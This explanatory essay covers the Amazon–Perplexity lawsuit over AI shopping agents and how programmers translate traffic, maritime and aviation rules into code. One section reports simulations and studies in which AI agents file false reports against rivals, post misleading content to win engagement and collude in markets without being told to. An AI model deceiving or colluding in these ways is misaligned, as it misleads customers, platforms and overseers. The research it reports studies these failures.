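Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. It accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated demands to stop. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and said people should be free to choose which AI they use. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since agents don't see the advertisements shown to customers, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story.

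In March 2026 a federal court in California barred Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the judge found strong evidence of access without Amazon's authorisation. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the appeals court held that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

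The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying that other claims, including tort claims, remain open. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon returned to the lower court later that month and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon says that what Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers. This could matter a great deal, because the ruling relied on a description of Comet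 in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Amazon wrote a rule against outside agents and tried to use a hacking statute to enforce it on an agent's maker. Under the August ruling, it can still enforce its terms against its customers, but few retailers want to sue their customers. It can also block agents, as it did in September with Muse, an agent made by Meta. Blocking prevents violations instead of punishing them, and Amazon can do it without a judge's approval.

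The law professor Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, worries that if every website could back its terms with legal penalties, people might have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need some power to keep out hostile programs. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address Amazon's complaint about secrecy, but it would also make them much easier to block, even for a shop whose real concern is its advertising revenue. It is therefore hard to set a norm on identification without also setting one on when a shop may refuse an agent that has identified itself.

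No court or legislature has settled that second norm for shopping agents. Meanwhile, Amazon can influence it through its seat on UCP's Tech Council. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) notes that the companies joining the protocol have held very different positions on how open agent shopping should be.

### False reports among competing agents

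A marketplace that admits agents still has to deal with those that lie. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents on the open internet without shared rules or a way to settle disputes do not form a society, however often they meet. A platform can supply both, for example by penalising manipulation. It then has to find out who has manipulated whom, and the agents themselves are an easy source of that information.

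Ye and Steinhardt tested this in simulations of 4 to 64 agents over 15 rounds. The agents competed for votes on social media, for chatbot users or for fish in a shared lake. The simplest system removed every reported agent. The false reports described earlier came from badly trained agents on social media and in the chatbot market, where an agent benefits from the removal of any rival. In the fishery, where one agent's overfishing harms the rest, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders.

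The researchers then tried a system in which a small language model checked each report before any agent was removed. This helped in every setting, but a false accuser faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. A second system also removed false accusers, but it punished honest mistakes too harshly. In the chatbot market with the badly trained agents, it did worse than removing agents at random.

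The most consistent system gave each agent a reputation, R:

R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the checker upheld, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. The checker examines an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. If *k* is 3, one rejected report cuts a new agent's reputation to 1/3, so its next report can't trigger a check by itself. The agent then needs six upheld reports to get back to 2/3, or 18 if it has had two reports rejected.

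Ye and Steinhardt scored each system on how well it removed violators while sparing the others, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. Against the badly trained agents, the simplest system scored 1.33 on social media, 1.10 in the chatbot market and 3.14 in the fishery, while the reputation system scored 2.76, 2.39 and 4.47. The reputation system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. However, a language model decided what counted as a violation, and the study did not test agents that set out to fool the checker. On a real platform, whoever chose *k* would decide how many honest mistakes an agent could make before others no longer had to answer its complaints.

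Agents can also behave differently because of the others around them. Ye and Steinhardt cite studies in which agents trying to maximise engagement on social media learned to post misleading content. Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents that were unsure of a choice followed peers that seemed confident. They also point to competitive markets in which agents colluded without being told to. They warn that making each agent behave well on its own does not guarantee that a population of them will.

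These findings give a customer good reason not to rely on a norm that exists only in another agent's instructions. A shop might sincerely tell its agent never to invent a shortage, but the agent might still do so once it had to compete with other agents for sales. Testing the agent alone before release could miss this, much as tests of single trading algorithms miss collusion. Where a norm can be turned into a hard limit, such as the €120 cap, that is safer than an instruction.

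Written instructions can still be useful despite these results, but their effect depends heavily on the model that receives them. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the well-behaved agents had the same written rules as the badly trained ones but broke them much less often. The simulations do not predict how many shopping agents will lie, because the researchers deliberately made half of each population bad, and a real marketplace may have a very different mix.

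## What changes when a written rule becomes code?

A programmer who turns a written rule into code has to settle cases that the rule leaves open, and so writes part of the rule. Researchers call this translation "formalisation", whether the result is a program or a formula in logic. A rule such as "keep a safe distance" needs interpreting, but programmers can also turn the same speed limit into very different rules, even though it is already a number.

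### One speed limit, 52 programs

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They took speed readings from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during an hour-long commute and compiled a realistic set of speed limits to match. They gave both to 52 computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

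According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second group had to follow the law's intent, for instance by tolerating minor infractions. The third group received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing on it.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that programs written with the same data and the same speed limits issued anything from no tickets at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest programs could give a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none.

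The huge totals came from the question of how many offences one stretch of speeding contains, which the drafters of speed limits had little reason to ask. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but a car's computer takes readings all the time. Suppose a car does 33 miles an hour in a 30 zone for a minute, slows to 30 for a second, then does 33 for another minute, and the computer records its speed once a second. Four programs could apply the same speed limit and issue different numbers of tickets. One that counts readings issues 120, one that counts unbroken stretches of speeding issues two, one that ignores short dips in speed issues one, and one that allows a margin of five miles an hour issues none.

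The specification narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it. It also moved many decisions from the students to whoever wrote the specification, which is an improvement only if that person has some right to make them. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) presents the results as a caution against outsourcing this kind of coding, because seemingly minor details require someone with actual rule-making authority. When the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads where their own programs issued the tickets, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

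The programmers were students, not professional engineers, and nobody was going to pay these fines. A company would test its program more thoroughly and surely notice 500 tickets. But testing can't show whether one ticket or two is right for the drive with the short dip, because the law doesn't specify.

### Adding a lawyer

Legal training does not ensure that people encode a provision the same way. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had legally trained participants convert provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into code. The participants' versions became considerably more alike after checks that the code followed the programming language's conventions. These checks did not settle what the provisions meant, and participants still had trouble with ambiguous sentences and with terms whose meaning depended on other parts of the law. In *Explainability by design*,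 Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) observe that translating text into logical rules implicitly includes explaining the text. Two coders who would explain a provision differently will therefore encode it differently, and people who later rely on the code may never see either explanation.

A common remedy is to put a lawyer on the programming team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 15 teams, nine made up only of computer scientists and six that paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team turned an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells people whether bankruptcy can cancel their debts. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and one person may have all three, so a correct tool has to consider each separately. Only two of the 15 tools did, one from each type of team.

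Many of the computer scientists had misunderstood the law. Several teams believed, for example, that bankruptcy would cancel a debt from fraud if the debtor enrolled in school. The law students described the law correctly in discussion, but much of what they understood never made it into the code. They usually wrote an outline or flowchart for their partners, who treated it as the final authority and resisted spoken corrections. Some outlines left out how to handle a person with two kinds of debt, so the programmer guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

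The teams also changed a deliberately vague standard. Bankruptcy can cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", which courts judge case by case. Six of the nine computer science teams left the user to interpret the phrase. Another left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams found the courts' tests and turned them into questions with definite answers, but chose strict readings that made the law look harsher than it is. None of these teams set out to make bankruptcy policy, and the participants did not recognise the errors in their tools.

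The main task took the mixed teams less than three hours on average, so the error rate is weak evidence about a carmaker that spends years on its software. How the errors arose is more relevant, because makers of cars and ships also pass rules through a chain of specifications, and a mistake in an early document looks like an instruction to everyone who later works from it.

Language models can now draft such encodings very quickly, which would save a lot of labour, since a proficient human coder reportedly encodes only four or five pages of legal text a day. But a model's error rate is hard to interpret if researchers measure it against one expert's version. Experts' versions differed in Witt and colleagues' study, so a defensible reading could be counted as an error, and a match could just repeat an expert's arbitrary choice. If a traffic law gives no number, a model that adds one to the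 formula makes the same kind of choice as a programmer.

### A safe distance in metres

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, published a formula for the distance a car should keep from the one in front. It belongs to a set of driving rules that they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formula assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before it reacts and then brakes only gently. The safe distance is the smallest gap that would still prevent a collision:

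distance = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and r is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates at a until it reacts, then brakes at b, the gentlest braking it may use. The front car brakes at c, the hardest braking the formula allows for. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. By then its speed is v + a·r, and the third term is its stopping distance from that speed. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because the front car also moves forward as it brakes.

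Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres a second, or about 45 miles an hour. Let r be half a second, a be 3 metres per second squared and c be 8. The table shows what happens when b changes from 4 to 6.

| | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's stopping distance | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
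| Safe distance | about 43 m | about 24 m |
| The same gap in seconds | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. A car with b set to 4 would follow that advice and one with b set to 6 would not, although both keep a "safe distance" by the same formula.

In practice the maker sets b, which amounts to a promise that its car will brake at least that hard when the gap closes. On a dry road many cars can brake harder than 6, but hard braking is unpleasant for passengers, gives the driver behind less time to react, and is impossible on ice. A low value takes up more road space. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with b at 4 and about 2,500 with b at 6. Other drivers will also cut into a 43-metre gap, and the car then has to drop back again. The choice of b therefore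 affects everyone on the road, though no traffic code mentions it.

The Mobileye researchers proved that cars will not collide if they all follow the researchers' rules and the assumptions about braking and reaction times hold. The proof doesn't determine the right value of b, because it works with both 4 and 6 as long as each car can brake as hard as its maker assumed.

The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, addressed part of the problem in 2022 with IEEE 2846. An employee of Intel, Mobileye's owner, chaired the working group. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a maker's safety model must include in common situations. For example, a model for following another car must assume that the car in front may brake at up to some maximum rate, which is c in the formula.

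IEEE 2846 doesn't fix the value of that maximum. Raising c from 8 to 10 adds five metres to the distances in the table, so two makers' cars can both comply and still follow at different distances. The standard also leaves b open, because b describes the maker's own car. The standard's main benefit is that it gives regulators a common list of questions, so an authority can ask two makers for their values of c and compare them. If the authority set the values itself, it would be deciding how to trade safety against comfort and road space, as the makers do now.

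### The give-way rule in logic

At sea, researchers have translated the collision rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "within ten minutes". *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters in which the autonomous ship has to act. Whenever such an encounter has lasted for at least a set time, the ship must make the required change of course within a second set time and be free of the risk of collision within twice that second time.

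In the formula, the treaty's "early" action becomes a number of seconds or minutes, and its "substantial" change becomes a test of how far the ship has turned. When the conditions after "if" are false, the formula counts as satisfied whatever the ship does, so the thresholds in those conditions determine whether the ship has any duty.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) had to choose several such thresholds in *Staying on Spec*. They treat an encounter as head-on if the other ship lies within 10 degrees either side of the bow, points within 10 degrees of the opposite direction, and poses a risk of collision. A ship between 10 and 112.5 degrees to the right may be crossing. The treaty sets the 112.5-degree limit, which is where the overtaking arc begins. But it describes head-on ships only as meeting on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses", so the researchers had to choose an angle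 for "nearly", and they chose 10 degrees. In their tests, the predicted encounter also had to persist from 1 second to 2.5 seconds ahead. Those times suit the model ships they used, which were 1 and 2.6 metres long, but a freighter would need very different values.

In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues instead divide the view around a ship into 32 sectors and count only one as "ahead". If that sector is centred on the bow, it reaches about 5.6 degrees to either side. If another ship approaches on a nearly opposite course from 6 degrees to the left of the bow, the meeting is head-on under Dietrich and colleagues' thresholds, so the autonomous ship should turn right. Under the narrower definition, the other ship is off to the left, and a programmer who built the crossing rule on that definition would have the autonomous ship hold its course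 as the stand-on vessel.

Under the treaty, a mariner in any doubt about whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. A sharp boundary at 10 degrees leaves no room for doubt. Dietrich and colleagues' method could restore some, because it predicts a range of positions for the other ship, allowing for disturbances such as waves, and calculates the largest and smallest margins by which each condition holds. If that range crosses the boundary, the case is uncertain, much as it would be for a mariner, and the software could treat the meeting as head-on, but only if a programmer had thought to add that instruction.

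Code also needs thresholds for "risk of collision". The software in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) predicts how close another ship will come and how soon, and steers to avoid it only if both figures fall below preset limits. It therefore ignores a ship just outside those limits until the prediction changes. If no course and speed would satisfy all the constraints, it stops the ship. The programmers chose that last resort too, and it might be a poor one in a busy channel with traffic close behind. Four of the eight researchers work for ABS, the American classification society, so an organisation that certifies ships is also helping to develop methods that might steer them.

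Some rules never reach the code. Verma and colleagues report that almost all academic prototypes, and the decision-support products they looked at, encode only Rule 8, on action to avoid collision, and Rules 13 to 17, on encounters between ships. These rules are easy to express as angles and distances, but the "ordinary practice of seamen" in Rule 2 is not. A maker could therefore show that its ship obeys every rule in its software even though the software omits Rule 2, which covers situations where the other rules are not enough. The software also needs an order of priority for conflicting rules, which the treaty doesn't fully specify.

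### Costs in place of rules

Designers can also give a computer penalties to minimise instead of writing the rule themselves. The best-known example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration. An older system, TCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend according to logic that engineers wrote largely by hand. For ACAS X, the engineers built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned a penalty to each undesirable event. The largest penalty is for a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Smaller penalties apply to alerting the pilots and to reversing an earlier instruction.

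A computer then works backwards from the end of possible encounters. For each situation, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty, counting everything that may follow, and stores the results in tables. In flight, the system estimates the positions and motion of both aircraft and uses the tables to choose an action.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how penalties in code can act as a norm. Suppose engineers set a penalty of 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an alert, and the system picks the option with the lower expected penalty. If it stays silent, the risk of a near collision is 0.3%, which gives an expected penalty of 30. An alert would cut the risk to 0.1%, for an expected penalty of 10 plus 10 for the alert itself, or 20 in total, so the system alerts the pilots. If the engineers raise the penalty for an alert to 25, the total for alerting becomes 35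 and the system stays silent. Alerts need some penalty because pilots who hear many needless ones may start to ignore them. But the choice between 10 and 25 determines how much danger pilots may be in before they hear an alert, even if the engineers never state that threshold in words.

This method can cover far more situations than engineers could write out by hand, and it forces them to put a figure on each trade-off. But they adjust the figures until the simulated behaviour seems right, so a penalty of 25 for an alert need not mean that anyone thinks a near collision is 400 times worse. A pilot also can't tell from the list of penalties what the system will do in a particular encounter, but might be able to from a written rule.

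When two aircraft are in the same situation, comparing what each would lose by climbing or descending can't easily settle which should do which. If climbing is the best option for both, one still has to descend. TCAS resolves this by having the aircraft with the higher identification number reverse its choice. This is much like the rule that Robot 1 always goes first, and it works well here because neither aircraft loses much by descending.

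Aviation also differs from road traffic in who sets the numbers. In 2018, the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a joint standard for the airliner version of ACAS X, including the tables. ACAS X manufacturers therefore build to the same trade-offs, while each carmaker can choose its own b.

Ship researchers often use rewards in a similar way. When they train a ship's software by reinforcement learning, the method behind the simulated traders, they can subtract a penalty from its reward for breaking a collision rule. Müller and colleagues point out that the choice of training encounters also matters, because the software may never learn to handle a situation it has not met. They searched for encounters in which their simulated ship broke the give-way formula and added these to its training, after which it followed the formula more consistently. This search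 cannot find errors in the formula itself. If 10 degrees is the wrong angle for a head-on encounter, more training will make the ship apply that angle more reliably.

### Vague words or fixed numbers?

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave rules vague, because they can't foresee every case and a vague rule lets police officers and judges consider the circumstances afterwards. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement removes this opportunity, because programmers have to predict the circumstances. Lawmakers may also have assumed, when they decided how severe to make a rule, that people would apply it with some tolerance. A speed limit that costs a commuter one fine a year has a very different effect if a program enforces the same text and issues hundreds of tickets in an hour.

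Fixed numbers make machines from different makers more predictable to one another, which would help the two ships whose programmers had different ideas of "early". They also protect cautious makers from their competitors. If customers prefer cars that don't drop back whenever someone cuts in, a maker that sets b at 4 will be under pressure to move towards 6, and a legal maximum for b would relieve that pressure. Publishing the numbers also makes them much easier to challenge, because people can see how a carmaker, for example, has interpreted "safe distance".

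A value of b that suits a dry motorway is dangerous in snow, and legislators are slower than engineers to correct a wrong value. Separate values for wet and icy roads would solve only part of the problem.

British law on solid white lines shows how a rule can combine exact and vague terms. A driver may not cross a solid line on the near side of the centre, except to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour or less. The regulations list several other exceptions, including one for circumstances outside the driver's control. The speed threshold is exact, so everyone can know it in advance, while the vague exception covers situations the drafters did not foresee, such as a fallen tree.

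A programmer can copy the 10 miles an hour directly, but still has to decide what counts as outside a driver's control. Programmers therefore have to choose numbers even when a rule is vague, whether on roads or at sea. Authorities should probably publish the values that other road users or ships depend on, such as following distances and the angle of a head-on encounter, and keep the vague standard in law, with priority over those values. A court could then still find that a car was too close even if it kept exactly 24 metres away, as its program required.

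## Who decides which rule gives way when rules conflict?

Programmers usually decide, because lawmakers seldom rank all their rules. The COLREGs, for example, can require a ship to do two incompatible things, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) shows with an encounter between three ships. A faster ship is overtaking a slower one, so the slower ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. But a third ship is crossing from the slower ship's right, so the slower ship is also the give-way vessel and must turn to starboard.

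The COLREGs deal with ships in pairs, and they don't rank the duty to turn for one ship against the duty to hold course for another. They do put avoiding a collision before both duties, because Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules in immediate danger. An officer would look at the distances and decide on the spot, but software needs a method prepared in advance. The three main methods are adding up penalties, ranking every rule, and ranking only some of them.

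### Adding up the costs

The most common method works like the penalties in ACAS X. The software multiplies the penalty for each breach by a weight, adds the results and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The table shows invented penalties for three manoeuvres by the overtaken ship, none of which leads to a collision. The weight applies to the duty to hold course.

| Manoeuvre | Breach of duty to turn | Breach of duty to hold course | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 1.25 | Total, weight 1.5 |
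|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Turn slightly | 6 | 3 | 9 | **9.75** | 10.5 |
| Turn sharply | 0 | 8 | **8** | 10 | 12 |

With a weight of 1 the ship turns sharply, and with 1.5 it carries straight on. At 1.25 it turns slightly, which breaks both duties and leaves the other two crews unsure what it will do. A programmer who raised the weight a little to make the ship steadier might not expect this. Real programs have many more weights and manoeuvres, and Lercher and colleagues object that changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit.

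A weighted sum also lets any gain make up for any loss. If the sum includes fuel use, a large enough fuel saving can outweigh a breach of the collision rules, unless the programmer has set the weights to prevent it. But the method always gives an answer, and it can allow a minor breach of one rule to avoid a serious breach of another, as a sensible officer would.

### Ranking every rule

A full ranking uses no weights. The software compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the rule on collision comes first, then the one on turning, then the one on holding course, the overtaken ship turns sharply. If the last two are swapped, it holds its course. Anyone who knows the order and how the software measures a breach can predict the result.

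This clarity makes the method rigid. Suppose a fourth manoeuvre broke the duty to turn by 0.1 and the duty to hold course by 1. It looks like the best compromise, but a ranking that puts turning first would still favour the sharp turn, which breaks the duty to turn by 0. Somebody also has to rank every pair of rules, including pairs that the law leaves open, and Lercher and colleagues think that is demanding for regulators.

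### Leaving some rules unranked

A partial order ranks rules only where its author is prepared to rank them. For the COLREGs, that means ranking collision avoidance above both duties and leaving the duties unranked against each other. One manoeuvre is then at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one.

Under a partial order, none of the three manoeuvres in the table beats another, because each does better on one duty and worse on the other. The order still rules out pointless breaches. For example, a sharp turn alone beats a sharp turn combined with slowing down, if slowing down gains nothing and only worsens the breach of the duty to hold course and speed. Of the three approaches, a partial order follows the treaty most closely, but it leaves the ship with several acceptable manoeuvres, and something else has to pick one.

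In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues applied this approach to self-driving cars. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the parts maker Aptiv. A rulebook is a partially ordered set of rules, some of which may rank equally. Each rule gives an outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance.

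The scores matter most when a car can't avoid breaking a rule. Under a yes-or-no score, briefly exceeding a limit of 45 kilometres an hour counts the same as speeding for an hour, so the researchers suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

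One of their experiments shows how ranking collisions by fault can change what a car does. The researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of a test car, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was doing 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When its planning software treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The researchers then gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault than to avoiding those caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane, where the crash would be faster but the other vehicle would be at fault for driving on the wrong side of the road.

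A carmaker has a reason to rank fault first, since it may have to pay for crashes that its car causes. The people in both vehicles would probably prefer the slower crash. Censi and colleagues concluded that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after an informed public debate.

They were content to leave the rest to manufacturers. For example, if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, a car passing a parked vehicle crosses the lane marking to leave more room. With the opposite ranking, it stays in its lane and passes closer. Developers at nuTonomy resolved such open points one by one until they had the full ranking that the planning software needed.

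The company's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety first and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. If there are 11 other groups, they can be ordered in nearly 40 million ways.

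### A guideline for ships

Lercher and colleagues extend the rulebook from a single car to several ships that respond to one another. In their version, regulators write part of the rulebook and shipowners write the rest.

The regulator writes a guideline that ranks general concerns without mentioning particular ships. The researchers drafted one for the COLREGs that ranks avoiding collision first and puts the duties to give way and to hold course below it, without ranking those two against each other. The draft is their reading of the treaty, and the IMO has not adopted it.

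When ships meet, software applies the guideline to each of them. It scores every course a ship could take against the rules, which are translated into temporal logic. When three ships meet, each has six scores, for collision, giving way and holding course with respect to each of the other two. The overtaken ship's two collision scores rank above its four duty scores. Neither collision score outranks the other, because the law doesn't treat hitting one ship as worse than hitting another. The duty scores aren't ranked among themselves either. A ship gets no extra credit for doing more than a rule requires, so once it complies it can pursue its own aims.

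Owners can then add to this legal ranking, but they can't reverse or remove any priority that the guideline sets. They can place private aims, such as a short route, below all the legal scores. They can also rank duties that the law leaves unranked, or combine them into one weighted sum.

The software next looks for an equilibrium, a set of courses (one per ship) in which no ship could do better by changing only its own course. The researchers count a set of courses as legal if each ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do.

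Private additions can't make an illegal set of courses into an equilibrium. Suppose the overtaken ship is on a collision course and could avoid the crash by turning. Turning is better under the legal ranking. The owner's additions can settle only comparisons that the law leaves open, so turning remains better however much fuel it uses. The ship would still change course, so the original set was not an equilibrium.

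Adding owners' preferences to the law can, however, remove legal equilibria. If two courses are equally good in law and one is shorter, an owner who cares about distance will abandon the longer one, and any equilibrium that included it disappears. One simulation with three ships had 102 equilibria under the law alone. Adding the owners' aims of reaching their destinations by short routes left 17. When one owner also ranked giving way above holding course, 11 remained, and when another owner chose the opposite ranking, six did.

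### How the ships agree

The ships still have to settle on the same equilibrium without revealing their owners' private aims. In the more thorough of two methods, each ship works out the equilibria by assuming that the others aim only to follow the law, except where it has reliable information about their other aims. It sends its list to the others, and the ships keep only the sets of courses that appear on every list. This works because each ship has its own owner's aims and can check its own course in each set against them.

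In the other method, the ships pass a single plan around, and each replaces its own course with the best response to the others' courses until no ship would benefit from changing its own. This averaged 11 to 18 messages in the simulations, compared with 22 to 271 for exchanging lists, but the ships sometimes settled on a worse equilibrium.

If several equilibria remain, a public formula picks one. It first minimises the total severity of collisions across all ships. It then scales the breaches of the two duties to make them comparable, adds them with equal weight and picks the equilibrium with the lowest total. This formula decides the case of the overtaken ship. The COLREGs contain no such formula, so Lercher and colleagues, who assume that the law supplies one, wrote it themselves.

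The partial order thus still relies on a weighted sum. The sum is less harmful here because it is used only to choose among legal outcomes, so it can't favor a collision for the sake of a tidier course. But whoever writes the formula still decides which duty gives way whenever the guideline and the owners' preferences allow more than one outcome.

### Thirteen breaches and four defectors

The researchers tested the method in seven simulated encounters of two to four ships. Each ship had a fixed list of possible courses and speeds, and the largest encounter had 164,934 combinations. No ships collided in the chosen outcomes. In the encounter that involved overtaking, every ship gave way as required, but the overtaken ship and the overtaking ship each broke a duty to hold course for the other.

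Across the seven encounters there were 13 breaches, ten of duties to hold course and three of duties to give way. For each breach, the researchers checked what else the ship could have done. They certified it as "forced" if the ship could have complied, but couldn't have reduced the breach without doing worse on a rule that was more important or unranked against it. All 13 met this definition. Three of them came from an encounter in which each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other, and all three ships turned to starboard.

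A certificate of this kind would help an accident investigator by showing that a breach wasn't needless, but it doesn't show that the ship favoured the right duty. The guideline doesn't rank the duties, so if the overtaken ship had held its course at a safe distance and broken its duty to turn, the audit could have certified that breach too.

The researchers also simulated four encounters with a defector, a ship that headed straight for its destination at full speed while the others responded lawfully. An auditor who knew the guideline, the available courses and what each ship did, but not anyone's private aims, could identify the defector in three of them. In the fourth, the supposed defector was the crossing ship, which had a duty to hold course for both of the others, so going straight ahead broke no rule. A ship can therefore push the others towards an outcome it prefers while acting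 lawfully.

The method is still some way from use at sea. Each simulated ship committed to a complete course before the encounter, whereas real ships adjust as they go. The guarantees assume that everyone follows the protocol, so they would not hold for a fishing boat whose skipper exchanges no lists. The certificates also depend on the courses the programmers included, and a larger set might contain one that avoids the breach. Adding courses or ships makes the search much longer. Three ships with 41 courses each have 68,921 combinations, and a fourth would raise the number to about 2.8 million.

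The guarantee that old and new law fit together also has a legal limit. It covers only changes that tighten the law, meaning that everything previously illegal stays illegal. Within that limit, regulators could rank two duties that they had left unranked, split a concern into finer ones, or put a port's local rules above the general ones. If their new priorities contradicted the old ones, regulators could use the method to find which priorities formed a circle. But if states excused overtaken ships from holding course in busy waters, conduct that used to be illegal would become legal, and the guarantee would not apply.

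### A ranking that no legislature made

Lercher and colleagues note that many existing programs for ships already rank giving way above holding course, some explicitly and some as a side effect of their design. This ranking settles the overtaken ship's dilemma in advance by making the ship turn, though no legislature or treaty conference chose the ranking.

The ranking is a reasonable default. The overtaking ship has to keep clear anyway and can see the ship ahead begin to turn, while the crossing ship must hold its course and relies on others to avoid it. The ranking works less well if the overtaking ship is already close on the starboard side, because a turn to starboard would cut across its bow. The rule on collisions overrides the ranking once the danger is obvious, but at middle distances the ranking can determine whether that danger arises.

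The researchers show that a regulator could make this ranking official by adding one priority to the guideline. They also tried a larger, hypothetical change based on Rule 18, which ranks vessels by type. A ship with conflicting duties would fulfil its duty to the highest-ranking vessel first. In an encounter between three ships, including a fishing vessel, this cut the number of legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 that disappeared, a power-driven ship broke its duty to give way to the fishing vessel. Such a rule would give fishing crews protection they don't clearly have now when several ships meet.

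If most software already ranks giving way first, publishing that ranking as guidance would require little of makers. Fishing crews and others who might want a different ranking could then object to it.

### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

German legislators wrote a ranking for self-driving cars, which became law in July 2021. Kirchmair (2023) translates and analyses the provision in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The provision requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system "designed to avoid and reduce harm". If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life or property, it must take their importance into account, with "the protection of human life having the highest priority". If the choice is between human lives, the system must not provide for "further weighting on the basis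 of personal characteristics".

This is a partial order that ranks human life above property but does not rank people by their traits, and carmakers may not add such a ranking. By contrast, shipowners using Lercher and colleagues' method could rank anything the guideline left open. A legislature that leaves two things unranked must therefore also decide whether anyone else may rank them.

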